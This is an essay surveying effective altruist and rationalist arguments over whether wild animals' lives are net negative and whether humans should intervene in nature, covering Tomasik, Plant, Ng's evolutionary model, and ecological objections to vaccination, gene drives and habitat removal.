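# Effective altruist and rationalist objections to intervening in nature against wild animal suffering

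## What are the critics arguing against?

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals in nature from hunger, disease, parasites, weather, injury and predation. Conservationists have historically looked after species, ecological communities and natural processes rather than individual animals, as Sandler and Palmer note in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (2025). People who worry about wild animal suffering focus on the individuals, so they see a deer starving in a healthy forest as a problem, whether or not a human caused it. Many of them favour intervention, which means deliberately changing the lives or numbers of wild animals for the animals' own sake.

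Much of the argument over intervention has taken place in two overlapping online communities. Effective altruists, who post mainly on the EA Forum, use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Rationalists, who post mainly on LessWrong, are interested in how to reason well. In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed "welfare biology", the scientific study of how well or badly wild animals' lives go, but on the forums the case for worrying about suffering in nature is mostly associated with the essayist Brian Tomasik.

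### Tomasik's argument

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering in the far future, hosts his best-known essay, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009). Tomasik starts from numbers. The food industry kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025), and wild populations are far larger than that. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, gave some rough figures in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours:

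| Group | Rough number alive | For each human |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.2 billion | 1 |
| Wild mammals | 88 billion | 11 |
| Wild birds | 200 billion | 24 |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 2 trillion | 240 |
| Fish | 10 trillion | 1,200 |
| Insects and other land arthropods | 100,000 trillion | 12 million |

The figure in the last row is the least certain, and Tomasik's own figure for insects is ten times higher. By either figure, the typical wild animal is very small and probably has no backbone.

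Most of these animals also die young. If a population stays the same size from one generation to the next, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to replace it, and the others die first. Tomasik quotes the writer Fred Hapgood as saying that over a lifetime a lioness might have 20 cubs, a trout 20,000 fry, and a cod a million or more. About 18 of the cubs and 19,998 of the trout fry would then die without replacing a parent. Biologists call animals r-strategists if their species has very many offspring, most of which die young, as trout and cod do. Most small animals, including insects and minnows, are r-strategists.

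An egg that dies before it can feel anything has not suffered, so Tomasik needs to know when feeling begins. He relies on a report for the European Food Safety Authority that recommends protecting fish and amphibians in experiments once they can feed independently. Young striped bass start hunting plankton a few days after hatching, and an average female produces nearly half a million eggs. Tomasik infers that a significant fraction of the young that die may well be conscious at the time.

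Many wild animals also suffer as they die. A zebra takes five or six minutes to suffocate in a lioness's jaws. Salmonella can kill a bird over one to three days of shivering, weight loss and tremors. Other animals starve in winter or die of thirst in a drought. Tomasik accepts that natural selection probably limits how miserable an animal can be during its life, since a permanently traumatised animal would function badly. He sees no such limit on suffering during death, because what an animal feels once death is certain doesn't affect how many offspring it leaves. Endorphins, the body's own painkillers, may dull the pain of some deaths, though he points out that prey often keep struggling violently.

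The last step is to weigh the death against the life. Suppose an animal lives for *T* days, enjoys an average of *h* well-being per day, and suffers an amount *D* in dying. Its life is net negative, meaning it contains more suffering than happiness, if *D* is greater than *h* × *T*. Tomasik says he would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild, which amounts to setting *D* at several years' worth of *h*. An elephant could still live long enough for its happiness to outweigh the suffering of its death. A mouse or small bird, with one to three years of adult life, probably could not, and a fish that dies in its first week has had almost no time to enjoy anything. Because short-lived animals are the great majority, Tomasik concludes that nature as a whole probably holds more suffering than happiness.

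Tomasik hedges this claim in several places. He calls his belief about most animals "somewhat controversial" and grants that scientists do not know whether insects feel pain. For insects he relies on expected value (probability multiplied by amount), on which even a modest chance that 10<sup>18</sup> insects can suffer implies an enormous amount of expected suffering. He adds that this amount is smaller if the intensity of a feeling depends on how much nervous tissue an animal devotes to it. He had also cited a proof by Ng that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, but his essay now notes that Ng and Zach Groff found a mathematical error in the proof in 2019. In the journal version, *The importance of wild-animal suffering* (2015), he wrote only that suffering "plausibly dominates happiness in nature".

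### Why the estimate matters

A LessWrong thread on veganism raises a problem for utilitarians, who judge an action by the total happiness and suffering that result from it. Many effective altruists are both utilitarian and vegan. When they give up meat, fewer farm animals come into existence, so presumably they think that life on a farm is worse than no life. But most wild lives seemed just as terrible to the thread's author, who concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about wiping out as many animal habitats as possible than about not eating a relatively small number of animals. The author asked whether anyone held this view or had an answer to it.

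One person replied that they doubted the average wild life is net negative. Another warned that the more sweeping a plan to improve the world is, the less likely it is to turn out well. A third agreed that humans should drastically change nature, but only once they have the technology and understand the system they are changing. Others referred the author to Tomasik's essays.

Tomasik does hold something close to this view. In *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering* (2016), he wrote that loss of wildlife habitat "should in general be encouraged rather than opposed". He reasoned that there are far too many small animals for people to look after, so the best option is to have fewer of them. He accepted that burning a rainforest causes severe suffering at the time, but thought that decades of smaller populations would outweigh it. By one set of estimates, vertebrate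 populations fell by about half in 40 years. Conservationists saw this as a disaster, but Tomasik cited it as a sign that human activity prevents more wild animal suffering than it causes. He thought there was a strong possibility that beef production does the same. He later said that he should have written "plant growth" instead of "habitat", because irrigating a desert destroys one habitat but ends up feeding more animals.

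For an ordinary utilitarian, the case for removing habitats depends on an estimate of whether the typical wild life is good or bad. If it is slightly good, she has the same kind of reason to protect and extend habitats instead. Negative utilitarianism holds that reducing suffering counts for more than adding happiness or, in its strict form, is all that counts. Someone who holds the strict form can want fewer wild animals even if their lives are mostly happy. Tomasik's 2016 argument draws on a related intuition, that creating a miserable being is bad while failing to create a happy one is not. A critic of habitat removal may therefore be disputing either the estimate of how good wild animals' lives are or the weight given to suffering.

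### From vaccines to habitat removal

Few proposals go nearly as far as Tomasik's. The mildest are things people already do on some scale, such as rescuing stranded animals, vaccinating wildlife and treating parasites. None of these is meant to reduce the number of animals.

A second group would change the ways humans already affect nature. Cities could fit glass that birds can see, and farmers could switch to pesticides that kill insects faster or less painfully. Shorb's example in the 80,000 Hours interview was reforestation. A United Nations programme encourages farmers and communities to plant forests, partly to store carbon. In many places they could plant either pine or broad-leaved trees, and each kind of forest supports different animals. Planners could choose the forest in which more animals flourish and fewer suffer terribly. Shorb says nobody yet knows how to work out which forest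 that would be.

Contraception can serve different purposes. Cities and farms often control rats with anticoagulant poisons, which make the animals bleed to death over hours or days. Contraceptive bait might keep the population at the same level without the poison. Contraception could also reduce the number of young that die. Suppose a pair of animals in a stable population has 1,000 offspring, of which 998 die early. If the pair had 100 instead, 98 would die, and the number of adults might stay the same. Researchers at Wild Animal Initiative discuss the method in *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* (2024), a paper in the charity's online library. But contraception can also shrink a population. It then counts as population reduction, which is intervention that lowers the number of wild animals, whether by contraception, killing or removing habitat.

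Genetic proposals are more ambitious. A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, and biologists could in principle use one to suppress a parasite. The philosopher David Pearce wants to go further and redesign animals so that they feel only what he calls "gradients of well-being". Such animals would feel no pain but would still avoid danger, because it would feel less good than safety. In *Should We Intervene in Nature?* (2009), Tomasik welcomed the idea as something for the future and said that helping wildlife significantly would take much more knowledge and technology than humans had.

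### What the organisations do

*Why Wild Animals?*, by Animal Charity Evaluators, estimates that the few charities working mainly on wild animal welfare receive less than $10 million a year between them, compared with $200 million for farmed animals. *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, draws on interviews with the leaders of five organisations. It found that the main tactic was outreach to academics, that the groups were cautious about controversial interventions, and that most of the work so far concerned mammals and birds. Little money was spent on interventions that could be carried out soon.

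Wild Animal Initiative, formed in 2019 when two smaller groups merged, fits that description. It spent about $2.3 million in 2023 on its own research, grants to scientists and building an academic field. Some supporters are annoyed that this work has produced knowledge but has not changed animals' lives. The EA Forum post *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?* (2025) complains that several years and several million dollars had produced no intervention or policy change that its author could find. Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, makes the public case for rescue and vaccination and calls for more research. Rethink Priorities compares possible interventions. Its researchers spent about 20 hours on each of the short studies behind *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals* (2026), which includes contraceptive bait for city pigeons and pheromones that stop rice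 pests from finding mates.

Habitat removal, by contrast, is advocated mainly in essays and comment threads. Abraham Rowe, who co-founded Wild Animal Initiative, made this point on the EA Forum in reply to a 2020 post, *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*. He wrote that people on the internet talk as if reducing populations were the whole project, but that most of them do not work on wild animal welfare. He recalled that attendees at the field's first summit, in 2018, had unanimously agreed that this was an unproductive way to think. Rowe is describing his own colleagues, but what the organisations publish and fund mostly supports his account.

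It does not fully support him. In *Core Concepts* (2023), Wild Animal Initiative lists as an open research question whether people should reduce a population whose members inevitably have net negative lives. The Rethink Priorities database includes a study of reducing spongy moth numbers and another of biofuel subsidies as a way to reduce invertebrate populations. The researchers concluded that effective altruists were badly placed to act on biofuel subsidies, and Rethink Priorities warns readers not to take the list as a statement of its values. Still, the organisations have not ruled out studying population reduction.

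### The critics and what each rejects

In a 2016 reply to Tomasik on the EA Forum, the philosopher Michael Plant rejects the claim that anyone has shown, or could show, that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. The 2020 post *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*, by an EA Forum member whom others in the thread call Jordan, rejects negative utilitarianism and any plan to start "purging the world of animal life". Hans Schönberg, an ethics teacher who wrote on the EA Forum in 2026, rejects treating net negative lives as an established theory, and killing invertebrates or destroying their habitats because of it. In a 2024 essay that also appeared on LessWrong, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the label "green" for an outlook that respects nature and what already exists, and distrusts mastery over them. He voices its objection to remaking nature without fully endorsing it.

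None of the three forum critics wants humans to leave wild animals entirely alone. Plant thinks targeted help, such as medicine and pain relief for sick animals, may be justified. Schönberg sees promise in contraception. Jordan wrote that very few people would object to fertility control if someone had thought through all the consequences, though he also thought it could go horribly wrong. He ended the thread by saying that the replies had addressed most of his concerns.

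This is consistent. Knowing that an animal is better off without worms is usually enough to justify treating it, but to justify preventing an animal's existence for its own sake, one has to judge its whole life, including whatever it enjoys. That judgement is much harder, and the critics mostly argue against people who think they can already make it.

The two judgements are not fully independent, however. An effective vaccine may leave more animals alive to breed, and Wild Animal Initiative points out that helping a population grow harms animals if its members have net negative lives on average. Someone who supports only the mildest measures may still need some idea of whether the extra lives are worth living.

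## Do most wild animals have lives worse than no life at all?

Tomasik's estimate depends heavily on how animals die. Plant (2016), in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, argues that this is far too little evidence for such an estimate. He takes no position on whether wild lives are good or bad on balance. He assumes for the sake of argument that only happiness and suffering matter to how well a life goes, so the dispute is about how much of each wild animals experience.

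### How bad would dying have to be?

Plant complains that Tomasik picks out the most vividly painful moments in nature and says little about ordinary days. Plant imagines aliens who notice that humans are often ill, hungry, bored, stuck in traffic or grieving, and conclude that human lives contain more suffering than happiness. Most people would think the aliens had left too much out. A zebra is sometimes hungry, thirsty and cold, but presumably it also enjoys eating grass, having sex and being with its herd.

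Plant's main example is a zebra that lives for 25 years, or about 13 million minutes, and takes 6 minutes to die in a lion's jaws. If the zebra's life is pleasant on average before the attack, then for its death to outweigh its life, each minute of dying would have to be about 2,190,000 times as bad as an average minute of its life is good. Plant finds it hard to believe that any death is that bad.

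The same calculation works for any animal. If it lives for time *L* and spends the final *d* of that time dying, the break-even ratio is (*L* − *d*) / *d*. The last three animals in this table are invented.

| Animal | Lifespan | Time spent dying | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, Plant's figures | 25 years | 6 minutes | 2,190,000 |
| Zebra, shorter lifespan | 9 years | 6 minutes | 788,000 |
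| Hatchling, quick death | 3 days | 6 minutes | 719 |
| Hatchling, slower death | 3 days | 1 hour | 71 |
| Hatchling, starvation | 3 days | 12 hours | 5 |

The second row is there because Tomasik looked up zebra lifespans for a reply on his website, Reducing Suffering, and found that wild zebras live about nine years on average. He said this made little difference to Plant's argument, and he is right in the case of zebras.

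For r-strategists the argument is much weaker. One can quite easily believe that an hour of dying is 71 times as bad as an average hour of a hatchling's life is good, and more easily still that an hour of starving is five times as bad. Plant considered an animal that lives 1.15 years and takes an hour to die, which gives a ratio of about 10,000. More cases would have advanced the analysis, though he thought they would not, because most of the animals in Tomasik's argument live for far less than a year. The table also shows how much depends on the speed of death. One reader of Plant's essay was frustrated that people disagreed so widely about this and asked whether any effective altruists were measuring how long young animals typically take to starve.

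### Can anyone compare the feelings?

The ratio shows how bad dying would have to be, but not how bad it is. Tomasik had written that it may be better not to exist than to be born as an insect, struggle for a few weeks, and then die of dehydration or in a spider's web. Plant thinks this kind of imagining is a mistake. He doesn't want to be a rock star, but he says this is no evidence that rock stars are miserable. Tomasik replied that he had compared being an insect with not existing, rather than with being a human. He agreed that people can still project their own feelings onto animals, for example by pitying a dung beetle because the thought of eating dung disgusts them.

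Plant's deeper worry is that nobody can check the answer. He and a friend could both know all the biology and still disagree about whether a zebra's pains outweigh its pleasures, with nothing further to look up. He contrasts this with guessing which of two oddly shaped containers holds more water, where they can weigh the containers and their guesses will improve with practice.

Weighing happiness against suffering is even harder across species. If lions and zebras have good lives and insects have bad ones, working out whether their ecosystem contains more happiness or suffering requires deciding how many unhappy ants offset one happy lion. Brain size doesn't settle this, because even if a zebra's nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pleasure, were a fifth the size of a human's, it would not follow that a zebra can be only a fifth as happy. Tomasik accepted that such comparisons are difficult,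 but pointed out that anyone who wants to preserve habitats for the animals' sake has to make them too.

Tomasik's main reply was more radical. He does not think there is any fact about how the intensity of a pain compares with that of a pleasure. He likened the question to whether Alice is a better employee than Barbara, which depends on whether someone chooses to measure finished projects, revenue or praise from colleagues. Choosing a measure of suffering, he argued, is a moral decision. He is close to a strong negative utilitarian and finds it "viscerally obvious" that a minute of being eaten alive outweighs millions of minutes of mostly mild happiness. He knows that other people find the opposite obvious, and he guessed that many, perhaps most, would judge that a zebra that lives a full 25 years has a good life.

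Plant answered that this undermined the original argument, because if there is no fact about how pleasure and pain compare, it cannot be a fact that nature contains more suffering than happiness. He accused Tomasik of making a bold claim about animals' minds and then retreating to a claim about his own values when challenged.

Plant is right that most readers would take "more suffering than happiness" as a claim about animals. Tomasik can restate it as a conditional, that if you give agony as much weight as he does, nature is bad on balance. But this gives people who weigh agony differently no reason to agree. Plant's own position is not much more informative, because he believes there may be a true answer but nobody can know it, which also leaves people with their own judgement.

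### Lions and flies

Plant's two further objections are less persuasive. He says Tomasik counts the suffering of prey but ignores the pleasure of predators. He grants that a zebra probably suffers more intensely than a lion enjoys eating it, but several lions may share the meal and go on enjoying it after the zebra is dead.

A commenter replied that this was double counting, because an estimate of how pleasant an ordinary lion's life is already includes its meals, just as an estimate for a zebra includes eating grass. Plant answered that hunting is dangerous, so lions probably need a stronger reward than grazers do. The commenter pointed out that the danger and effort also make a lion's life worse. The commenter seems to be right that predation isn't a separate source of happiness to add to the estimate. Plant's point holds only against an argument that counts the deaths of prey and leaves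 out the predators' lives, and he says that Tomasik's original essay did this.

Plant also accuses Tomasik of a "bait and switch" for using a dying zebra to show how terrible death is, then relying on the large numbers of fish and insects, which Plant suspects feel much less. Zebras have few offspring, so each one needs to learn from pain and pleasure how to stay alive, whereas flies have so many that some will survive even if all of them run "on autopilot". The animals with the worst lives may therefore be the ones with the least capacity to suffer.

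Tomasik agreed with the general trend but doubted that it was strong enough. By one estimate, land invertebrates outweigh all vertebrates combined, and their share of the world's neurons is probably even larger. Some of them also do more than react automatically. In one experiment, mosquito larvae learned to match their response to how dangerous a threat was, even though they may spend less than two weeks in the water. And many r-strategists are fish, small birds and small mammals, which most people believe can suffer.

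### Ng's evolutionary model

Plant thought the most promising way to learn about animals' feelings was to ask what the feelings evolved to do. If a mouthful of grass gave a zebra several days of ecstasy, the zebra would starve or a lion would catch it. If grass gave it hardly any pleasure, hungrier zebras would outcompete it. Ng had already tried to express this kind of reasoning mathematically in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995).

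Ng assumed that enjoyment rewards animals for doing what leads to reproduction and that suffering punishes them for doing what doesn't. Both must have some cost, such as energy or distraction, or natural selection would make them infinitely strong. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of animals that fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds.
- *E* is the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds, and *C*<sub>E</sub> is the cost of producing it.
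- *S* is the suffering of an animal that fails, and *C*<sub>S</sub> is the cost of producing it.

Natural selection favours a large difference, *E* + *S*, between the enjoyment of success (*E*) and the suffering of failure (*S*). But both feelings use biological resources, and there are *n* failures for every success, so the total used is *C*<sub>E</sub> + *nC*<sub>S</sub>. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering depend on resources in the same way, with each extra unit producing less additional feeling than the last. Selection then settles where *nE*′(*C*<sub>E</sub>) = *S*′(*C*<sub>S</sub>), where the prime marks the additional feeling per extra unit of resources. If failure is common, intense suffering uses a lot of resources in total, so selection gives each failing animal less of it. Ng thought that the number of failing animals would more than make up for this, so that total suffering,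 *nS*, would always exceed *E*. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that diminishing returns do not guarantee that suffering exceeds enjoyment. Suppose the amount of feeling is the cost raised to the power 3/4, which has diminishing returns as Ng required. The equation then gives *E* = *n*³*S*. If eight animals fail for each one that succeeds, the successful animal has 512 units of enjoyment and the eight others suffer 8 units in total, so enjoyment exceeds suffering by 64 to 1. With a power of 1/4, the successful animal has only 2 units of enjoyment, and suffering exceeds enjoyment by 4 to 1. With a power of 1/2, total enjoyment and total suffering are equal.

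The corrected condition is that suffering exceeds enjoyment if the *square* of the function has diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether this is true of real animals. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, because people's perception of many stimuli is roughly logarithmic, and found that either suffering or enjoyment could still be greater. They concluded that the model gives no reason to expect more of one than the other.

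In a talk about the paper, Groff said that the correction does not directly refute the intuitive argument from early deaths. But the model implies that if 99 of every 100 offspring die young, each of them suffers less than it would if only 50 died, so counting the deaths is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion.

The model may also be wrong about what makes animals suffer. Michelle Graham, a Wild Animal Initiative researcher who commented on the talk, pointed out that most ants never reproduce, so failing to reproduce is unlikely to mean the same for an ant as for a mammal. She added that evolution works with inherited parts and rarely finds the best possible arrangement, as the badly designed human spine shows. Groff agreed. In a note on his blog post *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, he warned that both the 1995 model and the corrected one are probably "deeply flawed".

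### How much the model mattered

Groff suspected that the mistaken result had influenced many people who had never heard of it, because writers on the subject often cited Ng or others who did. One reader commented on the EA Forum version of his post that they had thought most people who looked deeply into the subject concluded there was definitely net suffering, and now saw that this was not so. Tomasik, however, said he had only ever considered the proof an extremely weak argument. Friends had told him in 2006 that it was too speculative, and he agreed. He thought many people believed suffering predominates because most offspring die soon after birth. These two comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that the proof improved the view's reputation more than it influenced the reasoning of its best-known defender.

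The correction may since have had too much influence. Lukas Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, noticed effective altruists relying on the idea that evolution makes very common suffering milder. He finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and have little use for an undamaged leg. But a baby sea turtle is also very unlikely to survive, and if it does, it will need its limbs for decades. Natural selection doesn't favor reducing its pain during the first dangerous days, because every turtle that breeds was once a baby that benefited from avoiding injury.

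Hunger and fear are even harder to fit into the model. Hunger has to keep an animal looking for food however often it is hungry, so the feeling cannot have evolved to fade just because it is common. Gloor also points to suffering that does the animal no good, such as pain from internal parasites or from arthritis in old age. An animal in chronic pain can often still breed, but one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

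Most of these points make wild animals' lives look worse, but Gloor does not conclude that those lives are net negative. He thinks people should remain uncertain or study the lives of individual animals. Groff also gives such evolutionary arguments little weight. One commenter was not convinced that observation would do better, since someone who watches an animal all day still has to decide how much its pains and pleasures count.

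### Good moments in short lives

In *Positive wild animal welfare*, the philosophers Browning and Veit (2023) challenge what they call the "hellish" view of nature. They accept that wild animals suffer from many things and that the older, idyllic view was wrong, but they think writers on wild animal suffering have overcorrected. The animal research group Faunalytics gives some of their examples in a summary, *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*. Hunger is unpleasant, but animals enjoy eating and may also enjoy hunting or foraging. Even an animal that dies before it can mate may have enjoyed exploring. If the survivors live long enough, their happiness may outweigh the suffering of those that died young.

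The more young a pair of animals has, the less the few survivors raise the overall ratio of ordinary life to dying. Suppose a pair has 1,000 young. All but two die after three days, the other two live for ten years, and each takes an hour to die. The 1,000 animals together have about 246 hours of ordinary life for every hour of dying, compared with 71 for those that die early. If the pair has 20,000 young and two again survive, the overall figure is only about 80.

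Browning and Veit don't show that most wild animals have good lives. They say that people can only exchange intuitions without better ways to measure welfare. The person who shared their paper on the EA Forum still guessed that soil animals have lives worse than no life at all.

In a 2026 post on the same forum, Schönberg questions whether violent death is as bad as people imagine. When he was fourteen, a car hit him while he was cycling, breaking three vertebrae and several other bones and causing a lung injury that nearly killed him. He was conscious for about half an hour and felt no pain. He told his trainer that the car had barely touched him, and was euphoric to hear that a helicopter was coming. He rates the accident no worse than −1 on a scale where the worst experience of his life, being left by someone he loved, is −100.

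This is good evidence that a fatal injury need not hurt, but much weaker evidence about how animals usually die. Schönberg explicitly leaves out prolonged suffering, such as serious illness, and another commenter replied that disease and starvation are common in the wild and generally take a long time.

Schönberg also doubts that dying takes up much of a short life. He imagines a small invertebrate that becomes conscious a week before hatching and is eaten by a predator as soon as it hatches. If its death takes one second, that is one of its 604,800 conscious seconds. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that it is conscious in the egg. If it becomes conscious a minute before hatching, dying takes up one second in 60. If it becomes conscious on hatching, it experiences only dying, and if consciousness begins later still, it experiences nothing. Schönberg admits the example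 is simplified. He does not treat net negative lives as an established theory because, he says, nobody knows when consciousness begins.

Another problem with the example is that the week in the egg, which he calls peaceful, may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If so, no amount of such time could outweigh even one bad second.

In the comments, Schönberg said he would accept ten minutes of excruciating pain in return for 24 hours of fully healthy life. By contrast, he said, another commenter had equated a single second of such pain with 24 hours. The two rates differ by a factor of 600, but the zebra's life is worth living at either one. Six minutes of excruciating pain would cancel about 14 hours of healthy life at Schönberg's rate and about a year at the other, and a zebra that lives nine years has far more than that. The hatchling lives three days and takes an hour to die. If that hour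 is excruciating throughout, its life is worse than no life at either rate, since the hour cancels six days of healthy life even at Schönberg's. He could reply that insects feel less pain than he does, which he expects is true of bees, ants and wasps.

One commenter initially suspected that most wild animals' experiences are positive on balance. After a week of reading about insects, they offered rough figures and warned people not to take them too seriously. Predators seemed to cause about half of insect deaths, mostly within seconds or minutes. But around 10% of insects seemed to die within minutes or hours of coming into existence, before anything good could happen to them, and perhaps 20% had parasites eating them from the inside for long periods, starting with nonessential organs.

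The commenter now thought that some species probably have lives miserable enough to consider "ending their way of existence". They guessed there were few such species and still expected the typical insect's life to be roughly neutral. Another commenter suggested periodical cicadas as insects that might have good lives, because they spend 99.5% of their unusually long lives underground, with plenty of food and few predators.

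## Would intervening do more harm than good?

Someone who is sure that wild animals have bad lives can still oppose intervention, because it might make those lives worse. This worry applies even to vaccination.

### What a vaccine might do

Suppose a herd of 1,000 deer stays the same size from year to year. Its females bear 300 fawns a year, so 300 deer must also die. An infectious disease kills 120 of them, hunger kills 120 and predators kill 60. If a vaccine then wipes out the disease, the herd will grow, with more deer sharing the same plants, until deaths match births again. If it settles at 1,200 with the same birth rate, 360 deer will die each year. If predators take the same share of the herd as before, they will kill 72, and hunger will kill the other 288, up from 120.

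The vaccine has replaced 120 deaths from disease with 168 extra deaths from hunger and 12 extra from predators. There are also 200 more deer alive at any time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the disease compares with starvation and whether a deer's life is worth living. A crowded herd may also catch some other disease. The extra deer eat plants that would have fed insects. Tomasik would count having fewer insects as a benefit, but someone who thinks insects have good lives would count it as a loss.

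### Abrupt changes in ecosystems

The philosophers Delon and Purves (2018) make a more general version of this objection in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*. They accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it. But they note that writers on both sides agree that people should intervene only if they are confident enough that intervening won't make matters worse. Delon and Purves argue that no large-scale proposal meets this condition.

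One of their two examples comes from the philosopher Kyle Johannsen, who hopes that gene drives could make r-strategists have fewer young. He cites a study of wall lizards in which only 48 of 194 young reached sexual maturity. If females laid fewer eggs, fewer young would die. But having many young helps such a species survive a bad year. If the lizards had fewer young, predation, disease or a change in climate could drive them extinct, and their predators might then starve.

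Johannsen's solution is to engineer plants that the predators can eat. Delon and Purves reply that domestic cats hunt even when they aren't hungry, that plant-eating predators would compete with their former prey for food, and that the new plants might become invasive. Scientists could release a second gene drive to overwrite the first, but this might not reverse the effects on the ecosystem.

Delon and Purves rely on resilience, roughly how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts into a different state, as when savannah turns into desert. An ecosystem is more resilient if several species do the same job, because others can take over when one declines. Their second example is Pearce's proposal to turn predators into plant eaters, which would remove some of these backups. They therefore expect large interventions to make ecosystems less predictable. Climate change makes prediction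 harder still, since nobody knows what a given habitat will be like in 50 or 100 years.

They also raise a moral objection. Most people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. If predators starved because of a gene drive, whoever released it would have caused their deaths, whereas people now only allow young lizards to die. On this view, an intervention would have to prevent much more harm than it caused to be justified.

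The ecological argument is weakest where it moves from damaged ecosystems to suffering. Delon and Purves give good reasons to think that a large intervention could push an ecosystem into a degraded state, but not that animals suffer more there. They themselves say that the amount of suffering in such states varies greatly. They can support their more modest conclusion that large interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it. They don't object to freeing a deer from a fence, and they recommend small experiments that people expand gradually as they learn.

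### Is doing nothing any safer?

Tomasik replied on the website Reducing Suffering to a critic who raised similar doubts about side effects. He said the uncertainty was "somewhat symmetric", since it counts against leaving nature alone as much as against changing it. Changes would usually be harmful only if evolution had pushed ecosystems towards states that are unusually good for animals. Tomasik finds the reverse plausible, because he thinks ecosystems tend to settle into states where plants and animals are very abundant, so disturbances may reduce suffering more often than they increase it.

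This is a good answer to people who assume that inaction is safe, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to intervene. A donor with limited money might still prefer a cause whose results are easier to predict. The effects of the methods Tomasik favours are uncertain too. He isn't sure whether logging reduces animal numbers, because regrowing forest often produces more plant matter than old forest. He opposes most deer hunting because the plants the deer would have eaten can feed many smaller animals.

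Another essay on Reducing Suffering compares ecosystems with the human body, where molecules activate and suppress one another in long chains and a temperature change of a few degrees can be fatal. Doctors learned to treat high blood pressure and depression anyway, because the harm of not trying was too great. Economists also work on complex systems, and one of their models has over 5,000 equations.

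The essay concedes that medicine is arguably easier, because researchers can experiment on individual bodies. This is a large concession, since a drug trial can compare thousands of patients who can say how they feel, while an ecologist may have only a few similar lakes or forests and no agreed way to measure how the animals feel. The comparison with medicine shows that complexity alone doesn't make a problem hopeless, but it is little help in estimating how long this one would take to solve.

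### Does the objection apply to every cause?

In *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is intractable*, Mal Graham (2025) argues that people hold wild animal welfare to an unfair standard. Graham's example is glass that birds can see, whose overall effect on welfare is hard to predict even though window collisions may kill over a billion birds a year in North America. Some birds die quickly when they hit a window, while others suffer for hours or weeks. A bird that avoids the window may live another year or two before something else kills it, most often a predator. If there are more birds as a result, they will eat more insects. The only study to look directly at whether collisions affect bird numbers found no detectable effect, and other experts dispute the result.

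People rarely ask such questions about other causes. Someone who assesses a health programme in Malawi looks at its effects on Malawians and leaves out the animals they eat and the wildlife around them. Cameron Meyer Shorb makes the same point about anti-malarial bednets, which affect wild animals by changing the number of people. A commenter on Schönberg's 2026 post *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives* estimated that every dollar given to the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, removes 539 million years of soil invertebrate life, but was very unsure whether the true effect was even a reduction.

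Graham considers four ways of handling side effects:

- Count only the effects on those one is trying to help.
- Ignore any effects that one has no idea how to estimate.
- Assign a precise probability to as many outcomes as possible.
- Look for interventions that leave the size of wild populations unchanged, such as replacing rat poison with contraceptives on islands.

Graham doesn't endorse any of them, but argues that none makes wild animals a special case. Either aid workers and bird advocates can both count only the effects on those they're trying to help, or both have to consider insects too.

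This reply works only against someone who thinks wild animals matter, and that person could conclude that every cause is hopeless. It also doesn't address much of Delon and Purves's argument, because they object to re-engineering whole species and ecosystems, not to changing windows.

One reader complained that Graham had left out public opinion, which also affects tractability (how far effort can be expected to reduce a problem). Graham answered that California had banned some of the worst rat poisons and that 22 cities, including New York, had passed rules on bird-safe glass. Another reader suspected that these laws passed because people cared about dogs, children and birds of prey rather than rats.

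### Safer places to start

Even people who accept Graham's argument need an intervention to carry out. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare* says that cost-effective interventions people could carry out now were difficult to identify, though its author added in 2024 that his views had changed quite a lot.

Tristan Katz, who wrote his doctoral thesis on wild animal suffering and conservation, addresses this question in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026). In a summary on the EA Forum, he wrote that he treats effects nobody can predict as neutral on average, but gave two reasons for caution. Large disturbances tend to favour fast-breeding, short-lived species, which he thinks generally have worse lives. Some changes, such as extinction, are also very hard or impossible to reverse, which leaves people with fewer species for building better ecosystems later. Katz would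 weigh both risks against the expected benefit, though he doesn't say how much each should count. He rejects eradicating most predators on these grounds.

His first proposal is to vaccinate animals against only the worst diseases. Chronic wasting disease, for example, gives deer 15 to 34 months of neurological symptoms. If whatever replaces it is milder, the deer may be better off even if the herd grows and more of them go hungry. He also suggests eradicating the warble fly, which burrows under the skin of cattle and deer. It rarely kills them, so removing it should have a fairly small effect on their numbers. People have already largely eliminated it from domesticated herds without any wider ecological collapse.

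Katz would allow riskier experiments in cities, where people have already disturbed the ecosystem, and on islands or fenced land. Researchers could test gene drives there, including a type that stops spreading after a set number of generations. He was least confident about his suggestion to steer restoration projects towards ecosystems where animals have better lives.

Several commenters questioned the vaccination plan. One commenter could easily imagine another terrible disease replacing the first. Another thought the plan would work best where predators, rather than hunger, limit a population, because the survivors would still have enough to eat. But the same commenter pointed out that chronic wasting disease often limits deer numbers, so Katz's leading example may be a poor one. Prey surrounded by predators also tend to die soon after falling ill, so a vaccine would prevent less suffering.

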